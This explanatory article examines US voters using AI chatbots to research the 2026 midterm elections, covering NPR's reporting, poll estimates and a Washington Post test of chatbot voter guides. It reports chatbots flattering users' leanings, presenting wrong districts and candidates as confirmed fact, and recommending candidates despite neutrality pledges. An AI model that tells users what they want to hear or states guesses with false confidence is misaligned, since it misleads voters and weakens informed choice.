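# Voters Using AI Chatbots to Decide Their Votes in the 2026 US Midterms

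## What NPR reported, and how a chatbot answers a question about an election

Before the United States midterm elections of 3 November 2026, some voters used AI chatbots to find out what was on their ballots and to compare the candidates. On 5 October, Maham Javaid reported for the public broadcaster NPR that a growing number of voters were preparing for the elections with a chatbot's help. Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's term and fill every seat in the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state and local offices. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is a program that answers typed or spoken questions using an AI system called a large language model. Developers train the model on a great deal of text to produce likely continuations, and then train it further to be a useful assistant.

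### Adam Johnson's ballot

One of them was Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old from Morgantown, West Virginia. Johnson usually votes Republican, but he may choose a Democrat or a third-party candidate if the Republican belongs to Donald Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement, so he has to find out something about each candidate. According to Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026), which retells NPR's findings, he spent hours on his ballot with ChatGPT. He asked for a list of the races, then looked into the candidates and the issues he cared about.

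For the Senate race, he asked ChatGPT to consider his views on immigration and refugees. It replied that it could discuss his guiding principles and compare the candidates on criteria he selected, but that it should not manipulate his political views or tell him how to vote. It offered almost nothing on the Democratic candidate, Rachel Fetty Anderson, saying it had found too little about her views on immigration to attribute any to her.

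The blank is better than a guess. A program that produces likely text could easily have given a Democrat the usual Democratic position, and Johnson would have had trouble telling that from the result of research. But the blank leaves him with a lopsided comparison. Fetty Anderson is a former city council member in Morgantown, Johnson's town, and her campaign was tiny. The Green Papers' *West Virginia 2026 General Election* lists campaign finance totals up to 30 June 2026 of $49,913 for her and $4,624,145 for the Republican incumbent, Shelley Moore Capito. Capito first won her seat in 2014, so a search can draw on two terms of her votes and statements. A voter also can't tell from such an answer whether the challenger never took a position or the search missed it.

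Johnson told NPR that "ChatGPT is just kind of a people pleaser" and that it would speak well of whatever he leaned towards.

Other voters used chatbots to research little-known candidates in down-ballot races, which are for lesser offices such as judge or state legislator, or to check claims that were spreading online. Lisa Veldran, who used to work for the city council in Madison, Wisconsin, had Google's Gemini make a table comparing the candidates in her state's primary for governor. She treats chatbots as research tools that should not determine her vote, and she wonders who is behind them and what those people ultimately want. Lakshmi Iyer, a 50-year-old author in Pennsylvania, used Claude to build Ballot Lookup, a non-partisan, volunteer-run website where Pennsylvanians can look up who is on their ballot. She did not use AI to research her own ballot.

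The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had already reported on the practice on 4 July, including a warning from experts about factual errors and flawed assumptions. Its example was Chris Johnson, a 58-year-old in Atlanta who is a registered Republican and considers himself a libertarian. Before Georgia's primary in May, he asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian. In form, this is a comparison on the user's own criterion, like the kind ChatGPT offered Adam Johnson, but for someone who wants to vote for the most libertarian candidate, the answer is close to a recommendation.

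Rafael Batista, a postdoctoral fellow at Johns Hopkins University who studies the effects of AI on behaviour and society, warned NPR that a chatbot may pick out material that favours the side a voter already leans to, "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." A spokesperson for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, directed NPR to the company's web page *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), where OpenAI promises to monitor bias in its models and keep ChatGPT's responses politically neutral. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had made much the same promise in April. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), it committed to training Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. Tech Policy Press notes in *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that the two companies' statements are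 strikingly similar, and that both face pressure from critics on the right who accuse them of building models biased against conservatives.

Neither statement addresses Batista's second complaint, which is that AI companies do not disclose exactly how they train their commercial models or how those models come to use one source and not another, so outsiders can't easily work out what biases to look for.

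Javaid's report relies on interviews with several voters and a general survey figure on chatbot use. It has no count of people who use chatbots to choose candidates, and interviews cannot show by themselves that the number is growing. Tech Times UK wrote that about one in five voters consult chatbots about elections, citing a poll by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. But *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that one in five is the share who have ever relied on AI for election information, and that only 11% had done so in this election cycle. The Pew Research Center's October survey put the figure lower still, at 8% of adults, according to a local news site's article, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Pew's broader February survey, in which 49%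 of adults said they used chatbots, is of little help here because the uses listed in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) include news and medical advice but not elections.

NPR covered the subject again on the eve of the vote. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and that, unlike ChatGPT in Johnson's case, they were recommending candidates.

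### What is on a midterm ballot

A voter filling out a midterm ballot has to make many decisions, most of them about people he or she has never heard of. In 2026, all 435 House seats, 35 Senate seats and 36 governorships were up for election. Ballotpedia's *State executive official elections, 2026* counts 298 state executive offices in 43 states, including the governorships, 31 lieutenant governors, 30 attorneys general and 26 secretaries of state. The other 175 are offices such as treasurer and auditor. There are far more local seats. BallotReady's *The 2026 midterms in 6 charts* puts the year's open seats at more than 18,000 on school boards and 19,000 on city councils.

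Each voter sees only a small part of this, but that part can still be long. The West Virginia Secretary of State's (2026) list of 2026 races includes the US Senate and House, the state's Supreme Court of Appeals and Intermediate Court of Appeals, both chambers of the legislature, county commissions, boards of education and a parks district in Huntington. The list combines the May primary and the November general election, so Johnson could not tell even from this official page which races would be on his November ballot.

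Down-ballot races are hard to research because so few people write about them. A candidate for county commission may have no website, no voting record and no coverage beyond a name in a list. Many local contests are also officially non-partisan, so the ballot does not show a party. The information that does exist is scattered. Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Helping voters see what and who is on the ballot* describes a project in which journalists were trying to gather local races and propositions from 13 county websites. They had to handle each site separately, because one county might publish its ballot as a PDF and another as a web page.

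A voter guide lists the races and candidates on a particular voter's ballot, often with the candidates' positions. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* notes that such guides can raise participation, but that people who know little about politics are the least likely to use them. A chatbot takes less effort for these voters, who can ask a question in their own words and get a few paragraphs back. The same page also cautions that chatbot makers did not design their products to provide election information, and that the products can invent facts or reflect partisan bias.

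### From the question to the answer

Tracing how a chatbot answers Johnson's question about where the Senate candidates stand on immigration makes it easier to see how those faults arise.

The model receives more text than the question. The company puts standing instructions, known as the system prompt, at the start of every conversation. Anthropic explains that on Claude.ai these include explicit instructions on political neutrality. The earlier turns of the conversation come next, followed by the new question. Some chatbots also add notes saved from past conversations, or the user's rough location. The model continues all of this as one long text. By the time Johnson asked for a comparison of the Senate candidates by his own criteria, his opinions on immigration and refugees were part of the text that shaped the reply. The chatbot needed them to apply his criteria. However, a slant can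 also enter this way before the chatbot looks at any web pages, and two neighbours with identical ballots may get different accounts of the same candidate. MIT researchers studying this variation told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy.

Errors can also come from the question. If a voter asks why a candidate wants to close the county hospital, and the candidate doesn't want to close it, the chatbot may give reasons anyway, because an explanation is a likely continuation of the question.

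The model next either begins an answer or requests a web search. The choice matters because its training text stops at a certain date, the knowledge cutoff, and so omits any candidate who entered the race afterwards. An answer from memory reads as smoothly as one from fresh pages, so the voter may not notice the difference. For its April statement, Anthropic tested how often two of its models at the time searched the web, using more than 200 questions about the midterms, each with three variations. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95%. Anthropic concludes that people who ask about the midterms consistently reach up-to-date information. This slightly overstates the result, because the test recorded only whether a search began, not whether the pages were right or the answer followed them. All three sample questions that Anthropic printed also mention the year 2026,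 a strong hint that memory won't be enough, which is missing from a question such as how a sitting judge has ruled.

If the model does search, it writes its own short queries, perhaps the candidate's name and the word "immigration", and their wording affects the results. That query might miss a speech about refugee resettlement. Variations in a candidate's name can also affect the results. The Green Papers lists the Democrat as both Rachel Lee Fetty-Anderson and Rachel Fetty Anderson, and a page that uses one form may rank poorly in a search for the other. After seeing the first results, the model can search again or stop early and answer from what it has.

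The search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the chatbot reads some of them, often only in part. This is the main point at which information is selected, and it favours candidates who have more written about them. The choice of pages can also change the answer when respectable sources disagree. Ballotpedia counts 33 Senate seats up for election in 2026, while BallotReady counts 35 because it includes the special elections for the seats J.D. Vance and Marco Rubio left. Both counts are defensible, but a chatbot that reads only one of these pages will give its number without qualification.

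Some smaller tools limit their sources. BallotPal, a website about Democratic candidates in Pennsylvania, has a chatbot that draws only on the candidates' own campaign sites. Its makers accept that it may have no answer when a candidate's site omits an issue, and they call this a deliberate tradeoff for accuracy and transparency. Users know where the information comes from, but they see each candidate only as the candidate wants to be seen. A general chatbot can compare a campaign's claims with news coverage, but its users have to trust how it combines them or open the links.

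Finally, the model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it, which includes the company's instructions, the conversation and the retrieved pages. It also draws on its training throughout, and nothing guarantees that it will keep to the pages. Where they lack information, it may fill the gap with something plausible but false, which people in the field call a hallucination. It can also make mistakes when it has the right document. The journalists with the 13 county websites gave Claude the actual ballot pages, but they still had to refine their instructions by trial and error before it stopped adding unnecessary information, dropping fields and mangling names with accents.

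An answer can be biased at this stage without containing a false statement. It can give one candidate three paragraphs and the other a sentence, or open with one side's best argument and the other side's scandal. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes test questions that include everyday social and cultural ones, since these can bring out subtle bias in framing or emphasis. Anthropic marks a model down if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. The links that ChatGPT attaches to its web answers don't help much with this sort of bias, because they let a voter check a statement against its source but not find out what the answer left out.

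The companies have partly bypassed this process for voting logistics such as registration, deadlines and polling places. By 20 October, two weeks after Javaid's report, OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, for American users, information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local election officials. Anthropic planned a banner in Claude that sends people to TurboVote, a service from the same organisation. Neither arrangement supplies the candidates' positions, so the answer to a question like Johnson's still depends on what the search finds and how the model interprets it.

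## How many voters asked chatbots, and what they asked

Polls put the share of Americans using AI to learn about elections at anywhere from 8% to about 40%. The lowest figure comes from the Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), which reports that 8% of adults were using chatbots for this purpose in mid-October. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll conducted a few weeks earlier by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, in which 21% of adults had used AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, or planned to.

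In a national poll by the firm Change Research in May, 15% of registered voters said they expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The newsletter article *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports this result from the poll, to which caucusai had added two questions. The National Conference on Citizenship, a nonprofit that promotes civic participation, got the highest figure for election information, which about two in five people had looked up with AI. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that 56% of adults had never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics in general, so 44% had.

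The questions differ a good deal.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Van Green) | 12–18 October | 5,273 adults | They "are using" AI chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections | 8% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | They "have used or plan to use" AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
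| Change Research (caucusai) | 5–10 May | 1,892 people, weighted to match registered voters | They were "very or somewhat likely" to use an AI chatbot to learn about 2026 candidates | 15% |
| Verasight | 6–16 March | 1,000 adults | They gave at least one reason for using chatbots to inform themselves about politics | 44% |

### Why the counts differ

Much of the gap between Pew's 8% and AP-NORC's 21% probably arises because AP-NORC combined people who had already asked an AI system about the election with people who intended to. Many people who plan to read up on the candidates never do. Pew counted only current users, and it stopped interviewing 16 days before the vote, so it missed anyone who first used a chatbot after that, for example while filling out a ballot. The share of people who asked before the polls closed is therefore likely between 8% and 21%.

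The way the pollsters found their respondents can't explain much of this gap. Both drew on panels of randomly selected adults and interviewed some people by telephone, so both could reach people who avoid the internet. Pew's breakdown implies that about 3% of all adults were asking chatbots for suggestions about how to choose a candidate, while 10% told AP-NORC that they had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for. For candidates' positions, Pew's figure works out to 6%, against AP-NORC's 21% for learning about a candidate or issue. For voting logistics, it is 3%, against 12% for how to vote and 10% for how to register. AP-NORC's figures are three or four times as high on every topic, which suggests that the gap comes from the phrase its four items share, "have used or plan to use".

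That phrase continues with "AI", whereas Pew asked about chatbots, and many people read AI-written answers without opening a chatbot. Google and other search engines now put short AI summaries above or beside their results. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of adults came across them at least sometimes in August. 59% saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025, though part of the rise may be people noticing summaries that were already there. Someone who googled a candidate and read the summary could truthfully have said yes to AP-NORC and no to Pew. The National Conference on Citizenship's two in five may also include such people.

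AI search summaries may well reach more voters than chatbots do. In the Change Research poll, 62% expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, four times the share who named a chatbot. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a separate survey of 1,036 adults in July and August, 37% said they turn first to an internet search to check whether election news is true, and 4% said they turn first to a chatbot. As caucusai acknowledges, nobody seems to know how many political searches bring up a summary.

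In the political consultants' poll, leaving out earlier elections nearly halved the share of respondents who had relied on AI for election information, to 11%. That is close to Pew's 8%, which makes both figures easier to believe.

The wording of Verasight's question probably inflated its 44% figure. The question began "When using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics" and asked for the respondent's reasons, with "never" as one of five options. This wording implies that respondents already use chatbots this way, which encourages them to pick a reason. Someone who once asked a chatbot to explain a tariff, without thinking about an election, could have picked one.

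The effect of surveying registered voters instead of all adults is harder to judge. Registered voters care more about elections on average, but they are also older, and older people use chatbots less. Change Research also recruited respondents through targeted online advertisements and text messages, and everyone answered online. People who answer a political questionnaire after seeing an advertisement are unlikely to be typical, even after the pollster adjusts the sample for traits such as age and race. In this survey, 58% of respondents said they were very unlikely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, although one would expect people recruited this way to be fairly comfortable with chatbots.

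Percentages also get confused when writers change the group they refer to. Pew's 8% of adults is the same finding as 15% of chatbot users, because only about half of adults use chatbots. News coverage of Pew's general survey from earlier in the year has mixed up the two groups. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the nonprofit States United of chatbot answers to voters, reports that about four in ten *adults* use chatbots to search for information. A photo caption in McQue's NPR article gives the figure as 42% of chatbot *users*, which would be only a fifth of adults. The States United figure is more consistent with searching being among the most common uses.

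### How many people, and who they were

The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so 8% is about 22 million people. Pew's margin of error of 1.5 percentage points applies to figures near 50%. For 8%, the margin is about 0.8 points, which gives a range of 19 to 24 million. This range accounts only for random sampling error, not for the possibility that people who agree to join a survey panel differ from those who don't. Pew's cumulative response rate, which counts refusals at every stage since recruitment, was 3%.

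Not all of these people voted. In AP-NORC's summer survey, 61% of adults were sure they had voted in the 2024 presidential election. If the same share of chatbot users turned out this time, about 13 million voters had asked a chatbot about the election by mid-October. Turnout is usually lower in midterms, and chatbot users are younger than average, which would bring the number down. But people who look up the candidates are more likely than most to vote. The 8% figure is consistent with both McQue's description of "millions of Americans" turning to AI for election information and Van Green's description of "few Americans" doing so.

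Most of these people wanted to know about candidates. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* gives the purposes, of which respondents could name several:

| Purpose | Share of those using chatbots for election information | Rough number of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates' positions on issues | 76% | 16 million |
| Checking things they had heard or read elsewhere | 71% | 15 million |
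| Candidates' lives and careers | 65% | 14 million |
| Suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for | 40% | 9 million |
| Registration, polling places or voting by mail | 40% | 9 million |

Only 427 people in the sample used chatbots this way, so these results have a margin of error of 5.7 points and the numbers of adults are approximate. But the gap between how many asked about candidates and how many asked about voting logistics is far too wide to be due to sampling error.

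It also matches what people find difficult. In AP-NORC's summer survey, 63% said it was easy to find factual information about how to register and 54% about how to cast a ballot, but only 37% said the same about the candidates and their positions. Just 30% found it easy to know whether information about the midterms was true, which may be why fact-checking ranks so high on Pew's list. Fact-checking was the most common reason in Verasight's survey too, at 24% of adults, just ahead of learning about a current issue. About 8% wanted material for winning an argument.

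People who study chatbots and elections worry most about the 40% who wanted suggestions about how to choose. That group could include both people who asked which candidate to vote for and people who asked what to look for in a judge. More people would accept such help than have sought it. In March, 37% of Verasight's respondents were at least somewhat comfortable using a chatbot to help them decide their midterm vote, while by Pew's count only about 3% of adults had sought such help by October.

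Younger adults were the most likely to ask chatbots about the election. Pew found that 11% of adults under 50 were using chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those 50 and older, and it attributes most of this gap to younger people using chatbots more for everything. Change Research found a similar pattern in May, when 21% of voters under 35 and 8% of those over 65 expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The share was 21% among voters of colour and 12% among white voters, and it was slightly higher for men (17%) than for women (13%). It differed little by party, at 17% among people who planned to vote Republican for Congress and 15% among those who planned to vote Democratic.

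Undecided respondents were the least interested, at 9%, though they have the most obvious use for a chatbot's help in choosing. This weakens caucusai's argument that the 15% could decide close elections. A small group can still tip a close race, and the newsletter is right that young and non-white voters have been among the most persuadable in recent elections. Undecided respondents were also less likely to plan on using news articles, candidates' websites or any other source in the poll, so their low interest seems to be in politics generally more than in chatbots specifically.

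### Counting conversations instead of people

AI companies can look at what users typed instead of relying on what people remember. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 Claude conversations from the week of 21–27 September. In the United States, 5.75% of conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, users asked whom or what to vote for, which the company described as rare.

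In a sample of 250,000 conversations, 0.01% is 25 conversations, or about 2% of those about the election. In Pew's group, 40% of people had asked for suggestions about how to choose. These figures don't contradict each other, because the 2% is a share of conversations and the 40% is a share of people.

Suppose that 1,000 people each have ten conversations a week with a chatbot, about recipes, spreadsheets and everything else, during the ten weeks before an election. Together they have 100,000 conversations. If ten of these people each ask once whom to vote for, their requests are 0.01% of the conversations, but the people asking are 1% of the users. In general, if everyone who asks does so only once,

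share of people who ask = share of conversations × conversations per person.

If people have 100 conversations each, the share of people who make a one-off request is 100 times the share of conversations that contain it. Heavier everyday use makes such a request look rarer in the company's data, even if the same number of people make it. At Anthropic's rate of 0.01%, every 100 million conversations would contain 10,000 requests. The company didn't give total numbers of conversations or users, so an outsider can't convert that rate into a number of voters.

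The September week also came well before the election. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. If requests for a choice had stayed at 2% of election conversations, they would have made up about one in 1,000 US conversations that day. The real share may have been higher, because requests for help with a decision were much more common in conversations about judicial races and ballot measures, which many voters don't think about until they are filling in their ballots.

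None of this fully explains the gap between 2% and 40%. Some of the remaining difference may come from how questions were classified. The Atlanta voter who asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian could reasonably tell Pew that he had wanted suggestions about how to choose, while Anthropic might classify the same question as one about candidates' positions. A conversation that covers an entire ballot also counts only once. And Claude's users don't represent the people Pew interviewed, most of whom may never have used Claude. The 0.01% figure is therefore good evidence that people seldom used Claude this way in late September, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many voters asked any chatbot for a recommendation before 3 November.

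### Whether the number is growing

NPR's October story was headlined *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (Javaid, 2026). Checking whether use has increased requires an earlier survey with a similar question, and Pew ran one in February 2024. It asked 5,083 people, about half of its full sample, whether they had "ever used ChatGPT" to find out about that year's presidential election, and 2% said yes (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 142 Internet Topline*, 2024).

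The 2% and 8% figures come from questions that are only roughly comparable, so the actual rise may not be fourfold. The 2024 question covered only ChatGPT, and Pew asked it nine months before the election, when few people had reason to look up a candidate. Both differences lower the earlier figure and exaggerate the growth. Other differences have the opposite effect, because a presidential race attracts more interest than a midterm and "ever used" includes more people than "are using".

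In the February 2024 survey, 23% of adults had used ChatGPT and 2% had asked it about the election, or about one in eleven of its users. In October 2026, 15% of chatbot users had asked about the election, or roughly one in seven. These figures suggest that the increase came partly from a much larger number of users and partly from users being more willing to ask about elections, though the higher share of users asking may only reflect that October is closer to an election than February.

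AP-NORC's question about checking election news allows a cleaner comparison, because AP-NORC asked it in nearly the same words in the summers of 2024 and 2026, changing only "presidential" to "midterm". The share who would go to a chatbot first rose from under 0.5% to 4%. The margin of error on the 4% figure is about 1.6 points, so the rise is larger than sampling error would explain. It came even as the share of adults who followed elections and politics very or extremely closely fell from 52% to 41%. In the same two surveys, daily use of chatbots for information about the government rose from 6% to 11%, and the share who never used them for this fell from 69% to 51%. The share with little or no confidence that information from AI was reliable and factual also fell, from 64% to 49%.

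*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that the share of adults who got news from chatbots at least sometimes also rose, from 9% to 15% in the year to August 2026, although only 1% preferred to get it that way. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that overall use of chatbots rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026. The Pew Research Center (2026) cautions about this second comparison in its report's footnotes, because before 2026 it asked the question only of people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. The change probably matters little, since someone who has never heard of chatbots is unlikely to have knowingly used one.

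The evidence therefore supports NPR's claim, if it means growth since the last national election. The increase started from almost nothing, and its exact size is unknown. caucusai compares the increase with the early web, which 4% of voters used for political information in 1996, 18% in 2000 and 29% in 2004. Pew's 8% would put chatbot use between the web's 1996 and 2000 levels.

There is less evidence about growth during the 2026 campaign. The tenfold increase Anthropic reported between September and Election Day was in the share of conversations on one chatbot, and interest in any election peaks on the day. The company also said that more people used Claude during these midterms than during any previous US election, but that is to be expected of a product only a few years old. No pollster appears to have published a survey since 3 November asking whether people used a chatbot before voting.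 Pew published its articles on news and search summaries in December but conducted the interviews in August. It is unclear how many of the people who told AP-NORC in September that they planned to use AI actually did.

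## How chatbots work out which races are on a voter's ballot

Adam Johnson began by asking ChatGPT for a list of the races he could vote in. If such a list is wrong, a voter may research candidates who aren't on their ballot. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots for The Washington Post with addresses from every US county. Their figures imply that only about 41% of the guides named the right congressional district.

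### From an address to a list of candidates

To list the races at an address, a person or program first has to find every district that contains it: one for Congress, usually two for the state legislature, and several more for the county, city, schools and courts. The next step is to find which offices in those districts are up for election this year. Every House seat is, but a state senator may be halfway through a four-year term. The last step is to find each office's certified candidates, the people election officials have approved for the ballot. States United notes that the candidates can differ from one precinct to the next and change with every election.

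Official lookup tools find the races on a voter's ballot by matching records. The Voting Information Project's *Welcome to the VIP Specification documentation* describes a data format that lets a program find a voter's precinct, the small area officials use to organise voting, by comparing the voter's address with a list of street segments. The project's *street segment* page explains that a segment can cover only the odd or even house numbers, so people on opposite sides of a road may get different ballots. The format then links each precinct to its electoral districts and to the version of the ballot its residents receive. Google's *Elections*, a reference page for programmers, shows that looking up an address can return each contest's office, district and candidates. The results can cover more than a dozen kinds of district, and offices as minor as mosquito abatement officer.

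None of these steps requires guessing. The same address gives the same result until someone changes the data, and an address with no record returns nothing. More than 40 states and Washington, D.C., provide and review the data, according to Democracy Works' *Your Official Election Information, Delivered*. An official can still enter a street in the wrong precinct. Some of the data is also unofficial. The Voting Information Project's *Voting Location Lookup Tools* lists two public websites. One returns only data that election officials have provided and reviewed, and the other adds ballot data from a nonprofit. Google's service also includes unofficial data unless the programmer turns it off.

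A model that relies on web search usually can't find a page about a particular house, because lookup tools produce a result only after someone enters an address. It finds pages about towns, counties and ZIP codes instead, and has to infer the district from those. This works where the whole county or ZIP code is in one district, but the Congressional Research Service (2025) points out that such areas can be split between two or more. If the pages don't show which district is correct, the model may still give a district number, because a voter guide normally has one. A company can avoid this by connecting its chatbot to a lookup service.

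### The Washington Post's test

Duncan and Schaul (2026) worked with the data firm Promptwatch to test chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity for *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*. They gave each chatbot the same request, using one address in each of the country's 3,100 counties. It asked for a November 2026 voter guide that listed every race and gave the candidates' views on the biggest issues.

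If all six chatbots had answered for every address, they would have produced 18,600 guides. The published total is "more than 3,000", so the reporters probably divided the addresses among the chatbots or analysed only some of the answers. An even division would give about 500 guides per chatbot, enough to reveal large differences between them.

The chatbots failed to name a congressional district 48% of the time. Of the guides that did name a district, 22% gave the wrong one. The second percentage applies only to the remaining 52% of guides, so the shares of all guides are as follows:

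| Result | Calculation | Share of all guides |
|---|---|---|
| No district named | 100% − 52% | 48% |
| Right district | 52% × 78% | about 41% |
| Wrong district | 52% × 22% | about 11% |

*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) restated the first of these figures as "a nearly 48-percent error rate". A guide that leaves out the district has failed at the task, but the voter can see that it's missing and look it up. When the guide names the wrong district, nothing in it shows the mistake, and the voter may spend an evening reading about candidates who aren't on the ballot.

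Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ named the wrong district most often, each for more than one in five addresses. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search engine, did so least often, but Schaul and Duncan explain that this was only because they typically named no district at all. If all six chatbots wrote the same number of guides, Claude and Alexa+ accounted for at least 58% of the wrong districts, and the other four were wrong for an average of at most about 7% of addresses.

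These rates depend on how often a chatbot answers as well as on how good its answers are:

wrong share of all addresses = share answered × wrong share of answers.

The Post's ranking can't show which chatbot was the most trustworthy when it named a district, because it counts errors as a share of all addresses, including those for which the chatbot named no district. Suppose one chatbot names a district for 100 of 1,000 addresses and gets 30 wrong, while another names one for 900 and gets 180 wrong. The first has the lower error rate over all addresses, at 3% compared with 18%. But 30% of the districts it named were wrong, compared with 20% for the second, which also gave the right district for 720 addresses instead of 70.

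Counting one address per county also gives a county of a few hundred people the same weight as Los Angeles. Most counties lie entirely within one congressional district, so for most of the test addresses the county's name was enough to determine the district. Big-city voters often live in counties with several districts, where the answer depends on the street address, so chatbots may do worse for them than the overall 22%. But large cities also get more news coverage, which gives chatbots more pages to use. The request was also broad, and someone who asks only for their congressional district may get a better answer.

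### Three kinds of mistake

For an address in Missouri, ChatGPT listed a US Senate seat that wasn't up for election in 2026. Alexa made the same mistake in New York with Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer's seat. These errors are surprising because a chatbot doesn't need to locate the address to avoid them. Senators serve six-year terms, and Missouri filled its two seats in 2022 and 2024, so the state has no Senate race until 2028 unless a seat falls vacant.

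Wyoming did have a Senate race, but Claude named the wrong candidates. It wrote "Here's what I can confirm" and then listed Curt Meier, a Republican, against Ana Cordova, a Democrat. Both were running in 2026, but Meier was seeking re-election as state treasurer and Cordova was running for superintendent of public instruction, the official in charge of the state's schools. A voter who searched for either name would have found an active campaign, which makes this mistake harder to spot than an invented candidate.

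Google's AI Mode made two mistakes for one address in Maryland. It placed the address in the 5th Congressional District instead of the 4th, and it reported that the 5th District's congressman, the Democrat Steny Hoyer, faced a Republican challenger. Hoyer had announced in January that he would retire. The candidates for his seat, neither of whom AI Mode named, were Adrian Boafo, a Democrat, and Chris Chaffee, a Republican.

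Mistakes like these lead voters to prepare for the wrong contest. The official ballot doesn't change, so they may see the real candidates' names for the first time when they vote.

### Redrawn districts

States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In July 2025, Donald Trump urged Republicans to redraw them early, and Democrats in California responded with a new map. ABC News' *9 states have new US House districts for the midterm elections* (2026) lists Alabama, California, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina, Ohio, Tennessee, Texas and Utah as having new districts for November. The Associated Press estimated that about one in ten potential voters nationwide were in a different district than in 2024. A chatbot that relied on pages from 2024 would get those voters' districts wrong.

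Some official pages could also mislead a chatbot. The maps on the Census Bureau's *Congressional Districts* page show the districts in effect until January 2027. They are correct for a Texan looking up their current representative, but the November election was for the next Congress, which uses the new districts.

Missouri was harder still because some voters' districts changed twice. Ingram, Collins and Mulvihill (2026), in *Congressional map changes triggered frustration more than confusion for some Missouri voters*, describe Leslie Moody, a retired chemist whose Kansas City neighbourhood had been in the 5th District. A new map moved it to the 4th for the August primary, and court rulings in September moved it back to the 5th for November. A page about the primary would have been correct when written and only weeks old, so a chatbot that chose recent pages could still have named the wrong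 district. The US Supreme Court issued its final ruling on 25 September. The Post ran its first round of tests that month, so chatbots may have answered some of the Missouri requests while the map was still in dispute.

Jevin West, who co-founded the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, told the Post that chatbots struggle where information changes rapidly, but that voting is "not something that's changing that quickly". Missouri is an exception, but his point holds for most of the country, and redrawn maps probably explain only a minority of the wrong districts. The nine states with new maps contain about 820 counties, or 27% of the test addresses. If chatbots named districts equally often in every state, they would have to be wrong for more than 80% of the addresses in those nine states, and right everywhere else, for new maps to account for the whole 22% error rate.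 Yet many people in those states stayed in the same district. In Utah, 69% of potential voters got a new district number, and the 6.9 million people who changed districts in Texas are less than a third of the state's adults. Maryland, where AI Mode made its mistake, had kept its 2024 map. Comparing error rates in states with old and new maps would settle the question more directly.

### Errors copied from AI-written voter guides

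Georgia had also kept its map, but ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district for an address in Burke County. The Post traced the error to MyVoteGA, a website ChatGPT had cited, which listed the county in the wrong district and labels much of its content as AI-generated. Kevin Cronin, who runs the site, was surprised that ChatGPT had used what he called "a small beta site". He has since corrected the page.

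A voter who followed ChatGPT's link would have found a page that agreed with the answer. This weakens OpenAI's reply to the Post that ChatGPT search shows its sources so that people can judge their reliability. The link would have helped only a voter who noticed the AI label or also checked an official site.

Chatbots used some of these websites heavily. Ben Torres Ezrick, a former executive at the video platform Rumble, built the Ballot Brief by having AI agents compile candidate profiles from the web, and he hoped chatbots would be among its users. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Duncan and Schaul found many mistakes on the site, including a profile that combined two Californian candidates named Robert Garcia. The site also credited Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot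 repeated the error. Ezrick told the reporters that he strives for accuracy, and he changed how the site works after seeing their findings.

These citation rates show how easily a tiny operation can become a main source. Jacob Loukota, who runs a similar site, thinks chatbots favour his because it cites its own sources. If he is right, chatbots favour pages that look well researched, and an AI-written page can look that way even if its contents are wrong. The citation rates don't show how many of the wrong districts came from AI-written sites, because a chatbot can cite a page for one fact and get another from elsewhere.

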